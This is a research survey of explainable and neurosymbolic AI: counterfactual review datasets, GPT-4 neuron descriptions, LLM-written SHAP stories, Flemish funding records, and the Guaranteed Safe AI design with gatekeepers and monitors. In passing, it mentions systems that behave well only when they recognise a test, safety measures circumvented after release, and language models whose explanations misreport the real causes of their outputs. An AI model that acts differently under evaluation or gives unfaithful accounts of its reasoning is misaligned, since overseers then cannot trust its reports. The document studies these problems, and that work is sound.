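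One of the rules learned for the constructed documents came close to the rule that the researchers had planted. The word scores behind the learned rules matched it less well, recovering half of the labelling words for one network and only about a quarter for another that was nearly five points more accurate. A network can learn something other than the planted rule, and Sushil and colleagues suspect that the more accurate one relied on other words, though their list of labelling words also contained some unnecessary ones.

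The very high scores in the middle column also need some caution. The method measures each phrase's importance relative to the class the network chose, so the rule learner's input may already contain information about that class. Nobody can apply these rules to a new document by hand, because the importance values have to come from the network.

The rules still helped find a flaw. In the discharge notes, 70 per cent of the sepsis cases mention sepsis outright, and the first rules showed that the network relied on that word. A developer could remove those mentions and retrain the network. On the harder notes, where this shortcut was mostly unavailable, agreement fell and the explanation grew to 196 rules, which few people would read.

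### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

An explanation can match a network's predictions without identifying their causes. To find out whether a network reacts to bad service, one would want two versions of the same review that differ only in the service. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provides a collection of such pairs. Karel D'Oosterlinck was a doctoral researcher at Ghent, and his co-authors worked at Stanford and at the Technion in Israel.

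The dataset began with 2,299 real restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote these to change only one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise), bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five other workers then judged each aspect of each text, and five gave each text a star rating. In 99 per cent of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

If $x$ is the original review, $x'$ the rewritten one and $N$ the network that predicts the stars, the measured effect of the change is

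$$N(x') - N(x)$$

An explanation method receives only $x$ and has to predict this difference. Suppose the network gives one to five stars the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and after a rewrite that makes the food bad it gives 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. The effect is (0.3, 0.4, 0, −0.5, −0.2). If a method predicts (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4, −0.1), its error for this pair is the straight-line distance between the prediction and the effect, about 0.28. Abraham and colleagues also scored the predicted direction and size separately.

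They compared six published methods with a simple baseline. For example, to predict what happens if the food gets worse, the baseline finds another review with bad food and otherwise similar aspects, runs the network on it and subtracts the original output. For BERT, a widely used language model of the time, this baseline did best overall. Only two of the six methods matched the best score on any of the three measures. INLP, which erases a concept from the network's internal numbers, tied for the best prediction of the effect's direction. The other was S-Learner, which predicts the four aspects and fits a simple formula from them to the network's output. TCAV, which looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, did not match the baseline on any measure.

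The comparison was not quite even, because the baseline and S-Learner had information about which change to predict and used estimates of all four aspects, while TCAV and three other methods, including INLP, had neither. Even so, a method meant to explain a network ought to predict its responses better than a search for a similar review does.

Across the pairs, changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42, so BERT gave service more weight than people did. A faithful explanation of BERT's ratings has to report the 1.42-star effect.

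Later in 2022, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used the rewritten reviews for training as well as testing in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They trained a copy of the network to match the original's output for real reviews. Given only a real review and a signal such as "food becomes negative", the copy also learned to predict the original's output for the rewritten review. For BERT, the straight-line error fell from 0.74 for the best earlier method to 0.45. The error was 0.63 when the training pairs consisted of existing reviews with suitable aspects, which are much cheaper to collect. S-Learner's error fell only to 0.73 with the same human rewrites, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

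Another option was to have GPT-3 rewrite the review and run the original network on the result. With human rewrites as examples in its prompt, GPT-3 came close to the trained copy, and for an LSTM it beat one version of the copy, with an error of 0.49 against 0.54. It did clearly worse when the examples were existing reviews. Language models have improved so much since then that this simpler method may now be the better one.

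### Written explanations of single neurons

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, responds to. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that GPT-4 had scored highest.

The first test was whether a neuron responds to everything its description covers and to nothing else. Neurons responded to 64 per cent of the texts their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the texts the neurons responded to. One neuron described as responding to days of the week reacted to Wednesday but not to Thursday. GPT-4's scores did not reveal these errors because they are based on ten sample texts per neuron, five of them drawn at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its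 description is "2000 and 2001", the error is detected only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of detecting the error is 0.5 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether the neuron affects the output. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They then replaced the neuron's value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should become 2001. They did the same for groups of neurons with similar descriptions, using tasks about numbers, verbs and places. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions mostly had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Replacing whole layers did change it, as did replacing groups of hundreds of neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept, so the concepts were present but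 spread over many neurons.

### Newer tests

In *Flexible Model Interpretability through Natural Language Model Editing* (2023), D'Oosterlinck, Demeester, Develder and colleagues also proposed studying a model by editing it. They trained an editor that changes a model according to a written instruction, but they reported only a proof of concept and said that it didn't yet make the model any easier to interpret.

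Little work from the three universities on the inner workings of language models has turned up for 2025 and 2026, but this is only weak evidence that little exists. The prompt-counterfactual method from Antwerp is recent, but it is used to study a model's behaviour rather than its internal workings.

*LIBERTy* (2026) develops the idea behind the restaurant reviews further, but criticises CEBaB because a human rewrite only approximates the review that the same customer would have written after a different meal. It instead generates texts from an explicit causal model, so that changing one variable and generating again gives an exact counterpart, though the texts are artificial. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar test to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. It compares how much a concept affects the answer with how often the explanations mention it. For instance,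 if changing a job applicant's sex often changes a model's recommendation but its explanations mention only experience, the explanations are unfaithful.

### Approximating a model or reading part of it

All these explanations describe a network from outside, so each needs a score for how well it fits. In DeepProbLog, the step from concepts to answer needs no such score. S-Learner is similar in form to a concept-based model, since it predicts four named aspects and combines them with a simple formula. As an explanation of BERT, it had an error of 0.74. But if a restaurant site used S-Learner itself to predict star ratings, the formula would describe exactly how the aspects lead to the rating. The site might lose some accuracy, but Abraham and colleagues didn't measure this.

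Huang and colleagues reached a related conclusion by studying GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. More than 30 per cent of these descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which leaves unclear exactly which texts they cover. The researchers would prefer explanations in a strictly defined form, such as a programming language.

CEBaB's pairs could also test the concepts in a neurosymbolic system, by showing whether a concept called "service" stays the same when only the description of the food changes. One of Wu and colleagues' copies had a separate set of internal numbers for each aspect. When they traced which words affected the numbers for service, "friendly" and "waiter" stood out, but so did "delicious".

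## Studies with people: whether explanations help

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers who test explanations on people measure four outcomes. Preference is whether people like an explanation or find it convincing. Understanding is whether they can answer questions about the model, for instance what it would do if a value changed. Trust is whether they believe the system or act on its advice. Decision quality is whether they get more decisions right.

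An explanation can increase people's trust in a system, or their understanding of it, without improving their decisions. Suppose a bank's system is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a loan officer follows it in 60 of those 75 and in 10 of the 25 where it is wrong. She makes 60 + 15 = 75 correct decisions. The bank then adds a persuasive explanation to each recommendation, and she follows the system in 66 of the cases where it is right and 16 of those where it is wrong. She trusts it more, following it in 82 cases instead of 70, but she still makes 66 + 9 = 75 correct decisions. She may also fully understand that the model penalises short employment without being able to tell whether it should do so for a particular applicant.

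### Stories written from a model's scores

SHAP's attribute scores usually appear in charts that most people find hard to read. Martens's group in Antwerp had GPT-4 turn the scores into short stories. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) reports four surveys about this idea.

In the best-known result, a general audience called the stories convincing in 93.2 per cent of answers. The respondents were 66 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who each read two stories and answered yes or no. They saw no chart or competing text, so the figure shows only that the stories read well. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* as a preference for stories over plain SHAP output, which the question did not test.

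Another survey questioned 36 data scientists from the researchers' own network, who also saw the SHAP chart. They found the stories convincing in 77.8 per cent of cases, but only 38.9 per cent felt more confident in their own understanding. Five objected that the stories make assumptions that may be wrong.

The survey about images is harder to interpret. For each of six misclassified photographs, 82 people wrote their own explanation of the mistake and compared it with GPT-4's. GPT-4 was given the part of the picture that changed the classification when blurred. Respondents found its explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4 per cent of cases. Without that information, the figure was still 66.8 per cent, so much of the explanations' appeal had nothing to do with how the classifier worked. The researchers tested both figures against 50 per cent, which is a low threshold because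 choosing at random among "better", "equal" and "worse" would produce 67 per cent.

The remaining survey measured understanding by having 68 people act as bank employees and answer four questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of decisions that matched the model's.

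| Question | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8 | 33.8 |
| How would changes in two attributes affect the decision? | 64.7 | 48.5 |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Would you grant the credit? | 44.1 | 44.1 |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. The largest difference may be partly an artefact, because the prompt told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary and respondents had to pick the right summary. The second row is better evidence of understanding, because respondents had to predict the model's behaviour. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the difference could come from the cases. The last row doesn't measure decision quality, because nobody checked the decisions against whether applicants repaid.

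Stories also differ from charts in several ways at once. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) points out that the order of events, the amount of detail and the prominence of cues often change together, so a comparison like this one can't show which of these differences helped.

### Whether the stories match the scores

In one of the stories printed in *Tell Me a Story!*, a loan applicant lives in his own house, but in the table above it he rents. A respondent asked only whether a story is convincing has little reason to notice the discrepancy.

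Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, observe that earlier surveys measured preference, not faithfulness, and propose an automatic check. A second language model extracts each attribute's rank, value and direction of effect from the story, and a simple program compares these with the SHAP table. The check caught all 60 stories generated from scrambled tables. Of 60 stories written by people, seven were wrong or ambiguous, and the check wrongly rejected one of the 53 correct ones.

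The researchers also gave the language models tables with every direction reversed, so that scoring goals, for example, lowered a football team's chance of an award. In their stories, the language models changed 15 to 31 per cent of the directions back to the sensible version, depending on the model. With ordinary tables, they got at most about 4 per cent of directions wrong. This is a serious flaw because an explanation is most valuable when the model being explained has learned something absurd, which is when the language model is most likely to misreport it.

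Repeated checking removes many errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) sent error reports back to the language model that wrote the stories and had it revise them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful stories fell from 30 to 3 out of 100 after two revisions. The starting stories were the worst of four batches, which left more room for improvement. The same language model also wrote the revisions and extracted the facts for the check.

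These checks don't cover reasons added in the story, such as that a student's past failures indicate low engagement. SHAP tables contain no such reasons, but Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, want stories to state causes and effects. They propose seven automatic measures of how story-like a text is. One measures how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict when its sentences are shuffled. A high score doesn't show whether a reader learns more.

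### Effects on decisions

Marusich and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that the Antwerp surveys leave out. They recruited 320 people through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and asked them to judge whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Three quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

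The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they made people follow the system more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's case. Each condition had 80 people making 20 decisions each, so by a rough calculation the experiment would probably have detected a gain in accuracy of about five percentage points. However, GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions rather than a separate model's SHAP values, so the result may not carry over fully to the Antwerp stories.

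Explanations can improve decisions on other tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only its answers and 60 per cent for the model alone. People with explanations accepted 89.2 per cent of the model's right answers and answered correctly in 47.5 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, which together give the 72.5 per cent (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475).

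The results probably differ because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, but can't tell from a table of attributes whether a student really passed.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that stories about SHAP values did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks but did raise confidence. The readers were language models, so this is only weak evidence about people. The paper also cites earlier studies in which users rated empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

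### Health workers, patients and pupils

*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), from Verbert's group at KU Leuven, describes a dashboard that predicts a patient's risk of developing diabetes and explains the prediction in several ways. The final evaluation involved 45 health workers and 51 patients, recruited through Prolific. They preferred explanations that compared a patient's values with the wider data over those that ranked risk factors or showed similar patients.

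This sample is closer to real users than most. But the patients had been diagnosed at least six months earlier, so they no longer faced a risk of onset. A preference for one display also doesn't show that health workers give better advice with it or that patients change their habits.

In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), the group studied trust in a platform for learning mathematics. The 76 adolescents who took part were in three groups. One received recommended exercises, another could also steer the recommendations, and the third could also see the effect of steering. Seeing the effect raised perceived transparency and a combined trust score. The three groups did not differ significantly in how competent or honest they thought the platform was, or in whether they intended to return.

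The combined score is an average that includes transparency, so the rise in "trust" may partly mean that pupils found the platform clearer. With about 25 pupils per group, the study could detect only large effects, so its null results don't rule out smaller ones. In their comments, over a third of the pupils in the simplest group seemed to base their trust on the platform's design and usefulness, for example because the website looked professional. The trust scores came from a questionnaire, and Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system.

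### Learning which Sudoku steps people prefer

Bogaerts and colleagues set the costs of a solver's explanation steps by hand and suggested learning them from users later. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* learns these costs by asking people to choose between pairs of steps.

Its example has two explanations for the same Sudoku cell. One uses four known digits and three rules, and the other uses eight digits and one rule. The first is smaller, but the researchers consider the second easier to follow. After each choice, the program updates its weights $w$:

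$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\big(\phi(\text{rejected}) - \phi(\text{chosen})\big)$$

Here $\phi$ lists a step's features, the numbers of digits and rules, each divided by the larger of the pair's two values. If the user chooses the step with one rule, the difference is (0.5, 1) − (1, 0.33) = (−0.5, 0.67). With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and starting weights of 1, the weight for digits becomes 0.95 and the weight for rules 1.07. The real program uses more features, such as whether a rule concerns a row or a block. It also avoids pairs in which one step is no better than the other on any feature, because the answer would be obvious.

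In the study, 30 people trained the program and then compared its explanations with the smallest ones on a new 56-step puzzle. The table shows the percentage of the time they preferred each kind. The rest of the time they had no preference.

| Choices used for training | Learned explanation | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2 | 52.2 |
| 30 | 70.7 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 72.6 | 13.2 |

An older learning method did much worse, with 38.8 against 42.5 per cent after 50 choices. Every participant judged both methods and the difference is large, so the result is convincing despite the small sample. The result doesn't show how the learned costs compare with hand-set ones, because the smallest explanation counts digits and rules equally.

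The study measured participants' preferences, though, and never had them solve a puzzle with the help of the explanations. A direct test of whether explanations help would show someone a step and then ask them to fill in a similar cell alone. Sudoku steps are well suited to testing for an effect on performance because, like the arguments about LSAT questions, they are easy for a reader to check.

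### The missing comparison

We found no study that gives some people a neurosymbolic model and others a purely neural one, then compares what they understand or decide. The interpretability claim depends on such a comparison. This gap is not unusual for the field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites a paper whose title states that under 1 per cent of explainable AI papers validate explainability with people.

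The argument that neurosymbolic systems are interpretable is based on how they work. According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), they can typically be considered interpretable by design if the reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. Users can then trace a prediction to its symbols and correct mistakes. Experiments are needed to test whether people do this and whether they notice when the symbols have the wrong meaning.

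The closest experiment is in *Bridging the Gap* (2020). It gave one group symbolic explanations, which named the condition that an action requires, and another group saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. Both groups then tried to do the task themselves. This is a good way to measure understanding, but the experiment compared kinds of explanation rather than kinds of model.

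A test of the claim would need three groups: one for each of the two models and one that sees only predictions. The cases should include reasoning shortcuts, because readable rules might persuade people to accept a wrong concept. If each person made a single decision, detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60 to 70 per cent would take about 350 people per group. Fewer people would be needed if each made several decisions.

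## Grant and programme records: Flemish funding and European networks

Since July 2019 the Flemish government has funded AI research through a dedicated programme, alongside its ordinary research grants. According to its founding documents, the programme is meant to produce AI that combines data with human knowledge, explains itself and comes with guarantees, which is close to the aims of neurosymbolic AI. Such documents are good evidence of the government's aims and spending, but not of whether the research achieved those aims.

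### The plan of 2019

*Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (Vlaamse Regering, 2019), the policy note sent to the Flemish government in March 2019, mentions a total of 30 million euros a year. The final figure was 32 million. According to the Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation (EWI), this was in addition to the regular grants that two agencies already gave to AI projects. The minister, Philippe Muyters, conceded that Flanders could not match the budgets of the United States or China. The Brussels Times' *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that it could still make a difference "if we specialise intelligently".

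The table gives the division of the money, from EWI's *The three parts more in detail*.

| Part of the plan | Million euros a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12 | Strategic basic research at universities and research centres |
| Companies | 15 | Advice, shared projects and subsidies for firms that adopt AI |
| Training, ethics and public awareness | 5 | About 3 for education and training, 0.75 for a centre on legal and ethical questions, 1.1 for outreach |

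The research money goes to the Flanders AI Research Program, which imec coordinates. Its partners in the first cycle were the five Flemish universities, four publicly funded research centres (including imec) and Sirris, a technology centre for industry. TU Delft's *Flanders AI Impulse Program* says the government wanted to develop centres that already did excellent AI research, so the programme strengthened existing groups more than it created new ones.

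### Hybrid and trusted AI as a policy aim

The 2019 note set out four challenges for the researchers. The one closest to neurosymbolic AI, on data science, is subtitled "Hybrid, Automated, Trusted, and Actionable". It describes a decision-maker who must consider expert knowledge, huge amounts of data and many rules on safety, ethics and privacy. A system to help them should use existing knowledge as well as data, give guarantees on safety, ethics and privacy, and supply suitable explanations. EWI later summarised the challenge as making complex decisions by learning from data and reasoning with knowledge.

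DeepProbLog fits that description well, but so would much simpler systems. For example, a statistical model for hospital doses also combines data with expert knowledge if a pharmacist sets a few fixed limits. The note doesn't require logic programs or any other specific method.

Another challenge concerned systems of several independent actors, such as traffic control or energy distribution. Under the note, designers must be able to understand and steer these systems, which must be able to explain their behaviour to users at any moment and keep working when some parts fail or supply wrong information. The remaining two challenges were AI that runs on small, low-power devices and AI that cooperates naturally with people.

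Explanations and guarantees were thus official aims from the start, but the government didn't plan to measure them. The note's proposed indicators include additional international funding, collaborations with industry, start-ups, publications and the number of researchers who take jobs in Flemish companies. None of them measures how many explanations helped users or how many properties were proved. A team could therefore do well on these indicators even if its network's "red light" concept actually responded to pedestrians.

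EWI says that about 150 doctoral students, 100 senior researchers and 90 professors take part. In the first cycle, staff costs took 73 per cent of the research money, or about 8.8 million of the 12 million euros a year. Divided among 340 people, that is roughly 26,000 euros each per year, much less than a full-time researcher costs. Most participants must therefore be paid from other sources for at least part of their work, so the head count overstates how many full-time positions the programme funds.

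### The evaluation of the first cycle

The government commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Technopolis, which reported in September 2023. Van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues (2023), in *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie*, put the total for research at about 55 million euros from 2019 to 2023. They judged the research to be of high and often internationally leading quality, though this analysis only ran to the end of 2021. An expert panel thought the partners had achieved more together than they would have with separate grants.

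Between 2020 and 2022, the outside funding that participants attracted rose from 2.5 to 3.4 euros for each euro of programme subsidy, with relatively little of it coming from companies. It's hard to say how much of this the programme caused. Established professors apply for European grants anyway, and participants would have attracted substantial outside funding without any Flemish plan. The same applies to the seven European Research Council grants that the evaluators cite as a sign of the region's growing reputation, since these reward a scientist's own record, which may go back decades.

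Van der Graaf and colleagues recognised this problem in the programme's own indicators. For example, the number of doctoral students supervised by a participating professor includes students whom the programme never paid. They also criticised the plan's main goal, to "give an impulse" to digitalisation and the adoption of AI, because almost any activity meets it. Only one research indicator had a target, which was to raise the number of different organisations in publicly funded projects from 200 to 300. The programme easily met it.

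Some findings were less favourable. International collaboration was limited, both with other AI programmes and in joint publications. The expert panel found a few of the researchers' published software toolboxes very influential, but considered others little more than stored code. Few results reached companies, and a survey of Flemish firms showed hardly any change in their use of AI between 2021 and 2022, although one year is a short time to expect a change.

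The evaluators' proposed indicators for the next cycle include partner companies, new start-ups, licences and use of the toolboxes. Toolbox use would be some evidence that a verification tool such as Veritas is useful to others. It would not show whether a company's products became safer, which would require comparing systems or incidents before and after the company adopted the tool.

### The cycle from 2024 to 2028

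The current cycle runs from January 2024 to December 2028. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Flanders Artificial Intelligence Research program (FAIR)* lists more than 300 researchers and eleven partners: the previous ten plus ILVO, a research institute for agriculture, fisheries and food. University of Antwerp's *Flanders Artificial Intelligence Research program (FAIR)* gives the same description.

Five themes have replaced the four challenges: responsible AI, human-centred AI, sustainable AI, "productive and data-efficient" AI, and resilient AI, which has to cope with changes in its surroundings. The hybrid approach continues under data efficiency, which the programme describes as systems that need little data because they combine it with domain knowledge and expert experience. DeepProbLog showed this advantage on small training sets. The reason for adding knowledge has shifted slightly. In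 2019 it was partly to make decisions trustworthy, and now the stated reason is to save data. Trustworthiness has its own theme, which researchers can pursue without any symbolic component, as Martens's group does in Antwerp.

Neither university's record includes a budget. OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025) lists 32 million euros a year, with 12 million for research, but it also still lists the 2019 challenges, so the figures may be out of date. The consortium had asked for more than in the first cycle. The evaluators thought this worth considering, and their expert panel suggested a further 10 per cent, partly to hire seven software engineers to maintain the researchers' programs. Hiring them is a sensible use of money because much of the evidence in this field depends on code that doctoral students wrote and no longer maintain.

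The evaluators also advised the government to commit funds for five years, but to make the last two conditional on a review in the third year. If the government followed this advice, the review falls in 2026. The evaluators wanted people with more distance from the field to carry it out, not the programme's international advisory board.

A broader review could also affect the AI programme. *Uitgaventoetsingen 2026* (2025), a draft plan from Departement WEWIS, EWI's successor, sets out how to examine Flanders' financing of strategic basic research, which builds capacity for applications nobody can yet define clearly. The AI programme falls into this category. The review's deadline was 27 March 2026, and the department proposed combining it with a second review, due by July, of how universities turn research into economic and social value. A stronger emphasis on economic value would probably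 favour a fast tool for verifying tree ensembles over a proof that some gradients are hard to compute.

Political interest has meanwhile shifted towards the economy. In April 2026 five members of the Flemish Parliament called for an "AI offensive" and warned that Flanders was not prepared for AI agents. Their *Conceptnota voor nieuwe regelgeving* (De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a 2022 parliamentary resolution centred on fundamental rights and human control, while a 2024 note turned to growth and productivity. The 2026 note is mostly about jobs and the economy. It mentions the research programme for its work on coordination and autonomous learning among agents. Its proposals are not adopted policy.

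### Grants that researchers apply for themselves

Unlike the AI programme, the Research Foundation Flanders (FWO) lets researchers propose their own topics and chooses among them. OECD's *Research Foundation Flanders* (2025) puts the foundation's spending on AI research at about 22 million euros in 2024, nearly twice the AI programme's annual budget in the first cycle. Robin Manhaeve held an FWO doctoral fellowship when he and his colleagues published DeepProbLog, the best-known Leuven method, in 2018. The Flemish plan didn't exist until a year later, so DeepProbLog can't be a result of it, though later work on the method can be.

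The innovation agency VLAIO spent about 97 million euros on AI innovation projects in 2024, according to the OECD. Adding this to the plan's 32 million could count some money twice, because VLAIO also runs the plan's part for companies, partly through its regular subsidies.

The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual scientists, and De Raedt won one of its Advanced Grants in April 2024. KU Leuven said at the time that these grants last five years and are usually worth up to 2.5 million euros. That is usually at most half a million euros a year, about 4 per cent of the Flemish programme's annual research budget, but it pays for a single project in one group. De Raedt promised to identify the building blocks of neurosymbolic AI and create a framework for developing such systems. The formal definition of 2025 and the DeepLog software of 2026 correspond closely to these two promises.

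Manhaeve and colleagues acknowledge both the ERC grant and the Flemish AI programme in their 2026 software paper but, as is normal, don't say what each one paid for. One might have covered a salary and the other a graphics processor, or both might have paid part of the same salary. They also place the grant under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, although it was awarded more than three years after that programme's last year. They probably copied a standard sentence. Acknowledgements are therefore reasonable evidence that a funder supported a method, but poor evidence of how much it contributed.

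The ERC also funds work on constraint solvers. Guns's project, CHAT-Opt, is about solvers that interact with their users, including through step-by-step explanations and by learning which steps users prefer. Bogaerts's project, CertiFOX, is about solvers that prove their answers correct. Converting solver proofs into readable steps connects the two topics.

### European networks

The European networks paid for much less research than these grants did and mainly connected groups that already had funding. The most relevant is TAILOR ("Trustworthy AI through Integrating Learning, Optimisation and Reasoning"), which brought together universities and companies from across Europe. Linköping University in Sweden coordinated it, and KU Leuven was a partner. The European Union began funding TAILOR in 2020 and has since stopped. The network supported some joint research, as well as workshops, research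 visits and a shared research agenda.

The network's name reflects the hypothesis that combining learning with reasoning makes AI trustworthy. A network whose members already share this view is better suited to developing it than to testing it, because few of them have a reason to run an experiment that might show no benefit.

CLAIRE and ELLIS, both founded in 2018, are associations that outlast any one project. CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, covers all of AI, including symbolic methods. ELLIS concentrates on machine learning and has a unit in Leuven. Its units depend on their host institutions for money, so membership is a sign of a group's scientific standing and contacts more than of its budget. Belonging to such networks may also help with international collaboration, which the Flemish evaluators found to be weak, though they specifically recommended working with comparable research programmes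 in other countries.

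## Arguments from design: neurosymbolic methods in AI safety proposals

In 2019 the Flemish government asked for AI that comes with guarantees, but it didn't say what a guarantee should consist of. AI safety researchers have since given a detailed answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a design in which explicit, checkable parts surround an AI system that may itself be opaque. The paper reports no experiments, so the case for the design rests on reasoning about what it could achieve.

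The proposals start from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests also provide little evidence about how a system will behave in other conditions, or about a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues take civil engineering as their model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better structural theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

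### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification rules out sequences that could help produce a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system has to show that the risk of each sequence stays below a set limit.

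The world model is the main difference from robustness verification. A robustness proof shows that a car's decision to brake stays the same under small changes to the camera image. Proving that braking prevents a collision requires a model of the road, the speed and the other drivers.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. Occasional tests are at level 1, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the possible cases it has not yet covered. Level 9 gives a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to check.

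Even a level 10 proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Then one can count on the specification holding in the real world with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, this is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest short periods of operation, a monitor for signs that the model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller that can take over.

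### The closest methods from Leuven

All three parts have counterparts in the Leuven research, but Dalrymple and colleagues cite neither ProbLog nor any work by De Raedt, Manhaeve or Marra. They recommend probabilistic programs as world models but name other languages, such as Scenic, which describes driving scenarios. No shared project has turned up. ARIA, the British funder behind the largest programme on these ideas, supports theory teams in Tallinn, Manchester and Kent, among others.

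| Part | Closest Leuven method | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| World model | ProbLog rules about how actions lead to accidents | Long time spans, and a way to say that a probability is unknown |
| Specification | Logic rules with neural predicates such as "red light" | Assurance that the predicates mean what their names say |
| Verifier | Veritas's bounds, and solver proofs that a separate program checks | Use on an agent that acts in a world model |

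A ProbLog program could reach level 3 of 5 as a world model, the level for probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. Such programs are readable enough to audit, but those behind the Leuven shields rarely model more than a few steps ahead, because the circuits grow too fast. ProbLog also needs a probability for every uncertain fact, while Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to cover Knightian uncertainty too, where nobody knows the probability. For a pedestrian, they would list a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to prove safety for each one.

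DeepProbLog's rules almost exactly match level 4 of the scale for specifications, which describes logic built on neural components that link human concepts to physical states. Dalrymple and colleagues rank this above level 3, hand-written rules for limited properties. The higher ranking is doubtful in practice, because a proof about a predicate stays valid even if a reasoning shortcut has given that predicate the wrong meaning.

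The verifiers are the strongest match. Veritas gives the reliable upper bounds that level 9 requires, but on the output of a tree ensemble rather than the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that finding a proof is far harder than checking one, and that a checker can be just a few hundred lines of code. Bogaerts's proof logging relies on this difference, and the Leuven work on turning solver proofs into readable steps moves towards level 10. The probabilistic shield has rules and a small world model, but its theorem doesn't meet the definition because it sets no limit on the probability of an unsafe action.

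### How the British programme changed

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a research programme on these ideas, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds it with £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

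In November 2025 ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it was changing this plan because the strongest AI models had improved faster than expected. It cancelled an £18 million strand for developing specialised machine learning and moved the money to tools for formal modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple remains as an adviser, and the programme ends in late 2027.

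ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives another reason. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to use powerful AI than an open chat service, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA now regards that assumption as false, and a gatekeeper offers no protection if people can use such models without it.

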